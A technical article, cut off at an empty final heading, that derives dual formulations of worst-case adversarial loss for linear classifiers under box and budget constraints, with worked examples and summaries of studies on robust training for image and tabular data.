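# Dual formulations of worst-case adversarial loss under box and budget constraints

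## The worst-case loss and the duality it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine learning model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. Interest in these perturbations grew out of image classification, where researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network give a wrong label with high confidence. The worst-case adversarial loss is the largest error, on some chosen scale, that any permitted change can cause.

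Computing the worst-case loss requires specifying what the adversary may do. Two kinds of limit are standard. A box constraint keeps each coordinate of the altered input within a range, such as 0 to 1 for the brightness of a pixel, and a budget caps the total change. Finding the worst-case loss within these limits is an optimisation problem. Convex duality replaces constraints with penalties, which gives a second problem whose answer either equals the worst-case loss or overestimates it. The second problem is often more useful because guaranteeing that a model will withstand an attack requires an upper bound on the loss, and trying out attacks gives only lower bounds.

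### Scores, margins and losses

The theory is cleanest for the linear classifier. Its input x is a list of numbers, the features, and its score is w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature, w·x is the sum of the products w_j x_j, and b is a constant known as the bias. A positive score means the label +1 and a negative score the label −1. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin,

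m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

The running example is a classifier with four features, weights w = (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and bias −1.5. The input is x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4), each feature must stay between 0 and 1, and the true label is +1. The products of the weights and features are 2.4, −0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. They add up to 2.9, and the bias brings the score down to 1.4. Since the label is +1, the margin is also 1.4.

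A loss function turns the margin m into a penalty. The hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero when m is at least 1 and grows linearly as m falls below 1. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), a smooth curve that never reaches zero. In the running example, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.22, so by either measure the classifier does well on the unperturbed input.

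Now let an adversary add a perturbation δ, so that the classifier receives x + δ. In the example the box constraint requires 0 ≤ x_j + δ_j ≤ 1 for every feature j, and a per-example budget B requires |δ_1| + |δ_2| + |δ_3| + |δ_4| ≤ B. Write Δ(x) for the set of perturbations that obey all the limits, and φ for the loss as a function of the margin. The worst-case loss is then

max over δ in Δ(x) of φ( y(w·(x + δ) + b) ).

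Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, set up the image version in just this way, with one limit on the distance between the original and the altered picture and another that keeps every pixel in [0, 1]. A learner who wants a robust model puts this maximum inside the usual training problem:

minimise over w and b the average over examples i of [ max over δ_i in Δ(x_i) of φ( y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b) ) ].

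The learner chooses the weights first, and the adversary then chooses δ knowing those weights. The inner maximum changes each time the learner tries new weights, so training needs a fast way to evaluate it, preferably a formula.

### From the largest loss to the smallest margin

The hinge and logistic losses never increase as the margin m increases. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives the exponential loss, e^(−m), as another example. For any such loss φ, the adversary can maximize the loss by minimizing the margin.

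The proof takes a few lines. Write m(δ) for the margin after the perturbation δ. Suppose δ° is an allowed perturbation that makes the margin as small as possible; one exists, because the margin varies continuously and Δ(x) is closed and bounded. Every other allowed δ has m(δ) ≥ m(δ°), and since φ never rises with the margin, φ(m(δ)) ≤ φ(m(δ°)). So no allowed perturbation causes a larger loss than δ° does, and δ° itself is allowed. Hence

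max over δ of φ(m(δ)) = φ( min over δ of m(δ) ).

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use this identity in their study of how well robust training carries over to new data. One consequence is that a single perturbation is worst for all of these losses at once. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derive the worst perturbation separately for logistic and hinge loss and arrive at the same expression both times. It also covers plain misclassification, a "loss" of 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. If the smallest reachable margin is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. (The hinge loss does have a flat stretch. When even the smallest margin is above 1, every allowed perturbation gives a loss of zero, and δ° is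 one worst perturbation among many.)

Nothing so far has used the fact that the classifier is linear. That comes in now:

m(δ) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

The first part is the clean margin m, which the adversary cannot change, and the second is linear in δ. The adversary therefore only has to maximise the drop in the margin, −y w·δ, over the allowed set. We call the largest possible drop the penalty, P(w). The worst-case loss is then φ(m − P(w)).

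This second step fails when a neural network replaces the linear score, because the margin is no longer linear in δ. Yin and colleagues point out that even with one hidden layer, the function the adversary maximises can be non-concave.

For a linear classifier, the objective is linear and the constraints can be written as linear inequalities. A box constraint already has this form. A budget on the sum of absolute changes takes this form once each δ_j is split into non-negative upward and downward parts. The worst-case problem is therefore a linear program, which has an unusually complete theory.

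### Linear programs and their duals

A problem with two variables is enough to show that theory at work:

maximise 3u + 2v subject to u + v ≤ 4, 2u + v ≤ 6, v ≤ 3, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

Any point that satisfies the constraints gives a lower limit on the maximum. The point u = 1, v = 3 does so and is worth 9, so the maximum is at least 9. To prove an upper limit, we can add up the constraints. Tibshirani (2019) introduces duality with this kind of problem in *Convex Optimization for Statistics and Machine Learning*. Three times the first constraint is 3u + 3v ≤ 12, and since v is not negative, 3u + 2v is also at most 12. Adding the first constraint to the second gives a tighter limit, 3u + 2v ≤ 10. The point u = 2, v = 2 satisfies the constraints and is worth exactly 10, so the maximum is 10.

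The general recipe gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier, here p, q and s for the first three. Multiplying and adding gives

(p + 2q)u + (p + q + s)v ≤ 4p + 6q + 3s.

If p + 2q ≥ 3 and p + q + s ≥ 2, the left side is at least 3u + 2v, and the right side is therefore an upper bound on the objective. Looking for the best such bound is a linear program of its own, the dual problem:

minimise 4p + 6q + 3s subject to p + 2q ≥ 3, p + q + s ≥ 2, and p, q, s ≥ 0.

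The original maximisation is the primal problem. Its dual has one variable for each primal constraint except the sign conditions on u and v. The dual's best solution here is p = 1, q = 1, s = 0, with value 10.

The same dual comes out of a construction that works far beyond linear programs. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each constraint's unused room, or slack, times its multiplier:

L = 3u + 2v + p(4 − u − v) + q(6 − 2u − v) + s(3 − v).

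At any allowed point every slack is non-negative, so L is at least as large as the objective. The maximum of L over all non-negative u and v, without the three constraints, is at least as large as its maximum over the allowed points. It is infinite if either variable has a positive coefficient in L, and otherwise it is 4p + 6q + 3s, which is again the dual objective. In place of the first constraint, L falls by p for each unit by which a point exceeds the limit and rises by p for each unit left unused.

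Weak duality means that every feasible dual value is an upper bound on the primal maximum. It holds for any problem, convex or not. Boyd and Vandenberghe state it in *Convex Optimization* for minimisation, where the inequality is reversed. Strong duality means that the best dual value equals the primal optimum, so the duality gap between them is zero. Strong duality can fail in general, but for linear programs it fails only when the primal and dual are both infeasible.

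That exception cannot arise in the adversary's linear program. If the original input lies in its box, then δ = 0 obeys every limit, so the primal problem always has a feasible point and the best dual value equals the largest drop in the margin. By weak duality, any feasible multipliers give an upper bound on the drop, even if they come from a crude method and are not optimal. If that bound is below the clean margin, it is a certificate, meaning a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

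At the optimum, each constraint has zero slack, a zero multiplier, or both. This is called complementary slackness. In the example, v = 2, so the limit v ≤ 3 has slack and its multiplier s is zero. To see why the rule holds, consider L at the primal optimum with the best multipliers. It equals 10 plus the sum of the multiplier-times-slack terms, none of which is negative, so L is at least 10. But L cannot exceed its maximum over u and v, which is the dual value, 10, so every multiplier-times-slack term must be zero.

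The same rule applies to the sign conditions u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, so if a variable is strictly positive, its dual inequality holds with equality. We can therefore compute the multipliers from a primal solution. When u = v = 2, both dual inequalities become equalities, p + 2q = 3 and p + q + s = 2. With s = 0, these give p = q = 1.

A multiplier gives the rate at which the maximum rises as its constraint is loosened. Loosening the first constraint from 4 to 4.1 moves the best point to u = 1.9, v = 2.2 and raises the maximum to 10.1, a gain of 0.1, which is p times the increase in the limit. Loosening v ≤ 3 gains nothing, consistent with its multiplier of zero. These rates hold only near the original limits. Once the first limit reaches 4.5, the constraint v ≤ 3 begins to bind, and raising the first limit further gains nothing. At a limit of 6 the true maximum is therefore 10.5, while the old multipliers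 give 12. That figure is wrong as a forecast but is still a valid upper bound, because changing a limit changes only the dual objective, so the old multipliers remain feasible in the dual.

### Norm balls and dual norms

Much of the literature on linear classifiers leaves out the box and requires only that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some norm. The common choices are the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and the max-norm (the largest absolute change). The allowed δ form a norm ball, and the penalty then has a short formula.

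The formula needs the dual norm, written ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·z over all vectors z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Any δ in the ball equals −yεz for some such z, because multiplying by ε rescales the ball and multiplying by −1 or +1 leaves lengths alone. Then y w·δ = −ε w·z, since y² = 1. The smallest this can be is −ε‖w‖∗, so

smallest margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗, and P(w) = ε‖w‖∗.

The dual norm ‖w‖∗ depends on the norm that limits δ. Under a max-norm limit, the adversary can change every feature by the full ε. It moves each one against the sign of its weight (for a +1 label), which lowers the margin by ε times the 1-norm of w. Under a 1-norm limit, the features share a total budget of ε. Changing feature j by one unit lowers the margin by at most |w_j|, so the adversary uses the whole budget on a feature with the largest |w_j|, and the margin falls by ε times the max-norm of w. The 2-norm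 is its own dual, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

| Norm that limits δ | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Dual norm in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | Sum of the absolute weights | Every feature moves by ε | 6.5 |
| 2-norm | Euclidean length of w | Changes in proportion to the weights | about 3.77 |
| 1-norm | Largest absolute weight | Only the feature with the largest weight moves | 3 |

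The Lagrangian gives the same answer and an interpretation of the dual norm. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the adversary maximises −y w·δ + λ(ε − ‖δ‖) over all δ. The drop in the margin, −y w·δ, is at most ‖w‖∗‖δ‖. So if λ ≥ ‖w‖∗, δ = 0 is optimal and the value is λε. If λ < ‖w‖∗, the value is unbounded, because the adversary can take arbitrarily large steps in the worst direction. The dual problem is therefore to minimise λε subject to λ ≥ ‖w‖∗, and its solution is λ = ‖w‖∗. Each extra unit of ε thus lowers the smallest margin by ‖w‖∗, the dual norm of the weights.

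For the logistic loss under a max-norm limit, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the 1-norm of w. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts its analysis of gradient descent from this expression, without a bias term. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for any norm and a counterpart for regression. In regression, the squared error grows in both directions, so the adversary pushes the prediction further from the target on whichever side it already lies, and the absolute error grows by ε‖w‖∗.

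The choice of norm matters a lot when there are many features. Lecture notes from MIT use the max-norm formula to explain that a tiny change to every pixel can have a large effect even on a linear model, because the 1-norm of w tends to grow with the number of weights. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the 1-norm is 100, so changing every feature by 0.02 can move the score by 2. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.02 can move it by at most about 0.06.

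All of these formulas assume that the adversary can use the whole ball, but in the running example it sometimes cannot. With a max-norm limit of 0.5, the worst perturbation would take the fourth feature from 0.4 to −0.1, outside its range. The formula includes a drop of 0.25 for that feature, but stopping at 0 yields only 0.2. Ignoring the box therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, not always its exact value, because a larger allowed set cannot lower the maximum. An exact answer needs multipliers for both the box and the budget. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) carries out the same step for linear constraints with uncertain coefficients.

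## Choosing the allowed ranges and the budget

A worst-case loss is only as informative as its set Δ(x) of allowed perturbations. If the set leaves out changes that a real attacker could make, a certificate covers less than it seems to. If it includes changes that no attacker could make, training against it lowers accuracy for no benefit. The dual formulation cannot correct a poor choice of Δ(x), because it is derived for a fixed set.

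### Ranges, caps and reach

Two kinds of limit commonly apply to a single coordinate. The valid range, l_j ≤ x_j + δ_j ≤ u_j, contains the values that the data can take at all. A cap, |δ_j| ≤ c_j, limits the size of the change, perhaps because someone would notice a larger one. Each limit is an interval, so together they form another interval:

max(l_j, x_j − c_j) ≤ x_j + δ_j ≤ min(u_j, x_j + c_j).

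*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) combines the limits this way for images and also lets the cap differ from pixel to pixel. Changes in a patch of even colour are easy to spot, so the cap is zero where neighbouring pixels match and larger where the image varies. A cap of zero is also the natural choice for a feature that the adversary cannot change, such as a date of birth.

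Only one end of each interval matters to the adversary of a linear classifier. Lowering a feature reduces the margin if y w_j is positive, and raising it reduces the margin if y w_j is negative. The reach r_j is the room available in the harmful direction:

r_j = min(c_j, x_j − l_j) if y w_j > 0, and r_j = min(c_j, u_j − x_j) if y w_j < 0.

In the running example, x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.4), w = (3, −2, 1, 0.5), the label is +1, and the range is 0 to 1 with no caps. The adversary wants to lower features 1, 3 and 4, which can fall by 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. It wants to raise feature 2, which has a negative weight and can rise by 0.7. The reaches are therefore (0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4). A cap of 0.5 on each feature's change would reduce them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

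Reach depends on the input, the label and the signs of the weights. With the label −1, the same input would have reaches of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A learner therefore has to recompute a reach whenever its weight changes sign during training.

### The box without a budget

With a box and no budget, moving one feature does not limit how far the others can move, so the adversary moves each one by its full reach. The margin falls by the sum of |w_j| r_j. In the example, this sum is 2.4 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 4.9, so the margin falls from 1.4 to −3.5.

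Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, built and tested two models of this kind, with spam filtering and credit card fraud in mind. The label +1 marks malicious examples, and the adversary can alter only those. In their free-range attack model, each feature has a smallest and a largest value, and a number C_f between 0 and 1 sets how much of the available room the adversary can use:

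C_f (x_j^min − x_j) ≤ δ_j ≤ C_f (x_j^max − x_j).

At C_f = 0 there is no attack, and at C_f = 1 the adversary can use the whole range.

Their dual puts a multiplier u_j ≥ 0 on the lower side of each interval and v_j ≥ 0 on the upper side. These are the box multipliers μ_j, with one letter for each side. If u_j − v_j = w_j for every feature, the drop in the margin is

−w·δ = Σ_j [ u_j(−δ_j) + v_j δ_j ] ≤ C_f Σ_j [ u_j(x_j − x_j^min) + v_j(x_j^max − x_j) ].

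The dual problem is to choose u and v to minimize the right side. Adding the same amount to u_j and v_j keeps their difference at w_j but raises the bound in proportion to the width of the range, so at least one of the two is zero at the optimum. Therefore u_j is the positive part of the weight, max(w_j, 0), and v_j is the negative part, max(−w_j, 0). The penalty is a weighted sum of these parts and can be computed without a solver.

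In the running example, u = (3, 0, 1, 0.5) and v = (0, 2, 0, 0), so the penalty is 4.9 C_f. The prediction can change once C_f reaches 1.4/4.9, or about 0.29.

The restrained attack model assumes that an attacker who changes a malicious example too much also ruins its purpose. The adversary picks a target x^t, for instance the centre of the legitimate data, and each feature can move only towards the target. It can cover at most this fraction of the gap:

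C_ξ ( 1 − C_δ |x_j^t − x_j| / (|x_j| + |x_j^t|) ).

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ allows more movement, while a larger C_δ allows less, especially across wide gaps. Suppose the target for feature 1 of the running example is 0.2, so the gap is 0.6. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the feature can move 0.7 of the gap, a fall of 0.42. With C_δ = 1, it can fall by only 0.24.

This is still a box, and its dual reduces in the same way. A feature's reach is now the permitted part of the gap if the target lies in the harmful direction, and zero otherwise. For feature 1, the penalty is 3 × 0.42 = 1.26.

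Zhou and colleagues put both duals into the training problem of a support vector machine and compared the results with those of a standard one. Their test attack moved each malicious test point a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate point, deliberately following neither model. The table gives some of the accuracies. The artificial data have two features and well-separated classes, Spambase holds 4,601 e-mails with 57 features, and Webspam holds 350,000 web pages with 254 features.

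| Data | Classifier | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Standard | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| | Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| | Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| | Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| Spambase | Standard | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.680 |
| | Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
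| | Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| | Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 |
| Webspam | Standard | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.644 | 0.534 |
| | Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.658 |
| | Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| | Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 |

(The restrained classifiers come from separate runs, in which the standard classifier's accuracy differed by up to about two percentage points.)

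On Spambase the box helps a lot. Both kinds of robust training score about 12 points higher than the standard classifier at f = 0.7, and about one point lower when there is no attack. The free-range results show how a model built for the strongest attack fails when attacks are mild. With C_f = 0.9 on the artificial data, accuracy is 0.500 even with no attack, which is no better than chance, although a standard classifier separates the same data perfectly. On Webspam accuracy stays at 0.606 whatever the attack, as one would expect if the classifier gave every page the same label.

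The restrained model is much less prone to this. On a second artificial data set, where the classes overlap, its accuracy stays within about a percentage point of the standard classifier's at every setting. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 there, which forbids any movement when a feature and its target have opposite signs. On Webspam without an attack, the restrained model loses accuracy unless C_ξ is small, although Zhou and colleagues write that it loses none. At C_ξ = 0.9 its accuracy is 0.822, against 0.871 for the standard classifier in the same runs.

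They advise starting from the attacks that domain experts expect and strengthening the assumed attack until accuracy begins to fall. Their rules of thumb are C_f of at most 0.3, C_δ of at most 0.5 or C_ξ of at least 0.5. Even C_f = 0.3 lowers accuracy by 11 points on unattacked Webspam data. The constants can also differ between features, which is useful when an attacker controls only some features.

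### Ways to measure a budget

The free-range model is pessimistic because it lets every feature take its worst value at the same time. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, trace the problem to worst-case solutions that ignore what the adversary wants. A thief may escape an intrusion detector by copying sensitive data slowly, but slowing the transfer to nothing would defeat the purpose. A budget accounts for some of this tradeoff without a full model of the adversary's motives. It limits the total change, so changing one feature more leaves less change available for the others.

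How to measure the total is a separate choice, and it determines the type of optimisation problem. The table applies four measures to the running example. The limits are not in comparable units, so the drops are little help in judging which measure is stricter in general.

| Measure | Limit | Type of problem | Drop in margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.5 | Linear program | 1.5 | −0.1 |
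| Euclidean length | 0.5 | Convex, with a quadratic constraint | 1.89 | −0.49 |
| Number of changed features | 1 | Linear program after rewriting | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Sum of costs: 4 per unit for feature 1, 1 per unit for the rest | 0.5 | Linear program | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Weighting the absolute changes in the sum keeps the problem linear, because the weights only become coefficients on the upward and downward parts of each change. The two directions can have different weights. Using the Euclidean length instead keeps the problem convex, so duality still works, but the solver must handle a nonlinear constraint. Limiting the largest single change puts the same cap on every coordinate, so it is a box constraint rather than a budget.

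A limit on the number of changed features is not convex, but for a linear classifier with a box the worst case is still easy to compute. If the box lets feature j move by at most r_j, changing that feature shifts the score by at most |w_j| r_j, so an adversary who can change k features picks the k with the largest products. A linear program gives the same answer, with t_j, between 0 and 1, as the fraction of r_j that feature j moves, and the fractions adding up to at most k. Without a box, limiting the count would not bound the change in score, since a single feature could move arbitrarily far.

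*Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* uses this kind of budget for uncertain coefficients, with each deviation measured as a fraction of its own cap. A probability bound due to Bertsimas and Sim can guide the choice of k. (A budget can also cover several examples together, but here each example has its own.)

### When one limit makes the other redundant

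The box has no effect on the worst-case loss if the budget is small enough, and the budget has no effect if it is large enough. In the running example, suppose the budget B limits the sum of absolute changes. Without a box, the adversary would use the whole budget on feature 1, which has the largest weight. Feature 1 has a reach of 0.8, so the box makes no difference when B is 0.8 or less. The four reaches add up to 2.8, so when B is 2.8 or more, the adversary can use all of them and the budget makes no difference. When B is between 0.8 and 2.8, both limits affect the loss.

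These thresholds hold for one weight vector. The box contains every perturbation within the budget only if B is at most 0.1, because feature 3 is 0.1 below its upper limit. The budget allows every point in the box only if B is at least 3.0, the distance to the farthest corner. A learner who will try many weight vectors should use 0.1 and 3.0, which don't depend on the weights.

For image classifiers, both the box and the budget usually matter when the budget limits the sum of absolute changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses a budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. Under the budget alone, the formula would put all 12 units on one coordinate, which can change by at most 1. If coordinates are uniformly distributed, each can move an average of 0.5 in the direction that increases the loss, so we should expect the best step to change at least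 24 of them. Croce and Hein likewise calculate that the expected number is typically more than twice the budget.

They also found a flaw in earlier attacks, which first moved the altered image to the nearest point within the budget and then clipped it to the box. Clipping can leave part of the budget unused, so those attacks never reached some allowed images and made classifiers look more robust than they were. Projecting onto both constraints together takes essentially the same time.

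A cap on the change to each coordinate can be far tighter than the valid range without weakening an ℓ1 attack much. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports the tightest cap that lets an attack keep 95% of its success. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, that cap was 16 of the 255 brightness levels at a budget of 2, and 8 levels at a budget of 4. Using the whole budget under those caps requires changing at least 32 and 128 coordinates, respectively. Doubling the budget led to a tighter cap in 10 of 18 comparisons and to the same cap in the other eight.

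### Budgets as costs in tabular data

For images, the budget is a proxy for how visible a change is. That makes little sense for a table of transactions, where it is unclear whether changing an amount from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or why that would matter. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring the budget in money. For card payments, they use black-market prices to set the cost of faking a device type at $0.10, a new e-mail address at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at about $20. They add these costs across features, and criticise earlier work on decision trees for commonly using independent limits, which cannot capture the total.

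For numeric features, their training method uses one price for raising the value and another for lowering it, which fits the linear program directly. For categorical features, it represents each category as a list of zeros with a single one, allows fractions in between, and uses the lowest price of any actual change of category. The relaxed cost never exceeds the true cost, so every attack within the budget stays in the set. Lower bounds on the prices are therefore enough for a defender, since prices that are too low only enlarge the set.

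Underestimating the budget is more dangerous than overestimating it. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversaries with $1,000 to spend made large profits against models trained for a budget of $10. A single budget for all examples can also be wrong, because an attacker will spend more on a fraudulent loan of $500,000 than on one of $5,000. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried setting each example's budget to the attacker's gain minus a required profit. On home-loan data, training with one fixed budget did little against profit-seeking attackers, and a fixed budget of $4,000 even raised their profits. Training with budgets tied to the gain worked against these attackers and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

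Some attacks measure changes to features in terms other than money. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes LowProFool, an attack whose weighted norm penalizes changes more heavily in features that experts consider important, on the theory that experts would look at those first. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that needs no expert. Its attack limits each numeric change to a fraction of the feature's range, one thirtieth in most experiments, and then tries to change as few features as possible. Successful attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average. This measure is easy to automate, but it treats a full move across any feature's range as equally hard, whereas in Kireev and colleagues' work, changing the payment card costs 200 times as much as changing the device type.

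### Common mistakes

It is easy to choose a box that excludes the clean input by mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the range of a normally distributed feature can run from its 1st to its 99th percentile. A value above the 99th percentile is then outside the box, so the free-range limits force the adversary to lower the feature, even when that helps the classifier. The "worst-case" loss can therefore be lower than the loss with no attack. In the running example, if feature 2 were 1.1, its reach would be −0.1 and it would contribute −0.2 to the penalty.

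If an input lies outside the box and the budget is too small to bring it back in, no perturbation is allowed and the dual value falls without limit. A program that only checks whether the bound is below the clean margin would then certify every prediction. Widening the box or clipping the input before it reaches the classifier prevents this. If preprocessing rescales the features, the limits need the same rescaling.

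Even when the box is right, the choice of units affects what the budget allows. Suppose we record feature 1 of the running example in percent, as 80 instead of 0.8, and divide its weight by 100. The classifier is the same, but under a budget of 0.5 on the sum of changes, the same change to feature 1 now uses 100 times as much of the budget. The adversary changes feature 2 instead, and the smallest margin rises from −0.1 to 0.4. This apparent gain in robustness comes only from the change of units. We can remove the dependence on units by dividing each change by the feature's range, or replace it with a choice we can defend by setting explicitly how much of the budget a unit change in each feature uses.

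The hardest problem is dependence between features. A box lets each feature vary independently, but in real records a total equals the sum of its parts, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the number of all accounts. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models. Of these, 38 enforced valid ranges and types, 33 kept unchangeable features fixed, 28 dealt with dependencies, and only 13 did all three. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images badly distorted the distribution of a feature recording the state of a network connection, while a constrained version of the attack kept the records valid.

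Discarding invalid records after the attack can leave very few successful ones. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on loan data in which the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. When the attack ignored this formula, an average of 3.7 altered records both changed the prediction and passed the validity checks. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, the number rose to 2,071. Restricting the attack to features that a borrower controls raised it to 2,832, because all the altered records were then valid. On a data set of online payments, the same restriction cut the number from 94 to 4, probably because the model relied on features outside the attacker's control. Zeng and colleagues caution that their budget, which caps the change in each standardised feature at 0.1, is a stress test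 and not a model of what attacks cost.

The dependencies are hard to learn from data. Ben-Tov and colleagues automatically mined thousands of such rules, then tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages following their attack's instructions. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector, but the mined rules worked no better than changing only a few features, because the rules missed subtle relations such as those between different proportions of links.

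A linear dependency, such as a sum or an inequality between two features, can be added to the linear program as one more constraint with its own multiplier. The instalment formula multiplies and divides the features, so it cannot be added this way. Leaving it out makes the set of perturbations larger than it should be, so the dual value is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss but may be much too high.

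## Turning the constraints into a penalty for one example

When a box and a budget both limit the adversary, finding the largest drop in the margin is a linear program with one variable per feature. Its dual reduces to minimising over a single number, so the penalty P(w) has a short formula.

### Deriving the formula

Moving a feature in the direction that raises the margin uses up budget and gains the adversary nothing. If the clean input lies in its box, a worst perturbation can therefore move each feature in the harmful direction or leave it alone. Let t_j ≥ 0 be the distance that feature j moves. Each unit of t_j lowers the margin by |w_j|, so the adversary's problem is to

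maximise Σ_j |w_j| t_j subject to Σ_j t_j ≤ B and 0 ≤ t_j ≤ r_j for every j,

where r_j is the reach of feature j. Now attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the budget and a multiplier μ_j ≥ 0 to each limit t_j ≤ r_j. The Lagrangian is

L = Σ_j |w_j| t_j + λ(B − Σ_j t_j) + Σ_j μ_j (r_j − t_j).

Collecting the terms that contain t_j gives

L = Bλ + Σ_j r_j μ_j + Σ_j (|w_j| − λ − μ_j) t_j.

If any of the brackets is positive, L grows without limit as that t_j grows. Otherwise t = 0 maximises L, and only the first two terms remain. The dual problem is therefore to

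minimise Bλ + Σ_j r_j μ_j subject to λ + μ_j ≥ |w_j| for every j, with λ and all μ_j non-negative.

For a fixed λ, the cheapest choice of μ_j is the smallest one allowed, because r_j is never negative. That choice is μ_j = max(|w_j| − λ, 0), and substituting it leaves one unknown:

P(w) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ Bλ + Σ_j r_j max(|w_j| − λ, 0) ].

The minimum equals the penalty by strong duality, and any other λ ≥ 0 still gives an upper bound on the drop.

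In the running example the weights have sizes 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the reaches are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, and the clean margin is 1.4. With a budget of B = 1, some values of λ give these bounds:

| λ | Budget term Bλ | Box terms | Bound on the drop | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
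| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −1.6 |

The best value is λ = 2, which gives a penalty of 2.8. The adversary can lower the score by exactly this amount by reducing feature 1 from 0.8 to 0, which uses 0.8 of the budget, and using the other 0.2 to raise feature 2 from 0.3 to 0.5. The altered input (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) has a score of −1.4, so the prediction is now wrong and the hinge loss has risen from 0 to 2.4.

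Each multiplier is the rate at which the adversary could lower the margin further if its constraint were loosened slightly. The adversary would use a little extra budget on feature 2, which lowers the margin by 2 per unit, so λ = 2. The multiplier μ_j measures the effect of letting feature j move further while the total budget stays fixed. If feature 1 could move 0.1 further, the adversary would shift 0.1 of the budget to it from feature 2 and lower the margin by another (3 − 2) × 0.1, so μ_1 = 1. The other three μ_j are zero, because none of those features has reached the edge of its box.

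Croce and Hein solve the same linear program from the primal side, filling coordinates in order of weight. They use it to find the steepest step for an attack on an image classifier, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. For a neural network, the solution is the best step for a linear approximation of the loss, not the worst-case loss.

### What happens when one limit is slack

In the first row of the table, λ = 0 and the formula gives Σ_j r_j |w_j| = 4.9, the penalty for a box without a budget. In the last row, λ equals the largest |w_j|, so the box terms vanish and the formula gives B max_j |w_j| = 3.0, the penalty for a budget without a box. The true penalty can't exceed either value, because the dual minimises the formula over λ.

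By the thresholds found earlier, λ = 0 is optimal, and so gives the exact worst case, if the budget B is at least the total reach. The largest |w_j| is the optimal λ, and also gives the exact worst case, if the feature with that weight has a reach of at least B.

In the example, leaving out the box overstates the penalty by only 0.2, while leaving out the budget overstates it by 2.1. The box matters much more if the same input has the label −1. The reaches are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the penalty is 1.5. Leaving out the budget would give 1.6, but leaving out the box would still give 3.0, twice the true value. The box greatly reduces the penalty for an input close to the edge of its box in the harmful directions, and a formula without the box leaves out this reduction.

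### Unequal costs and linked features

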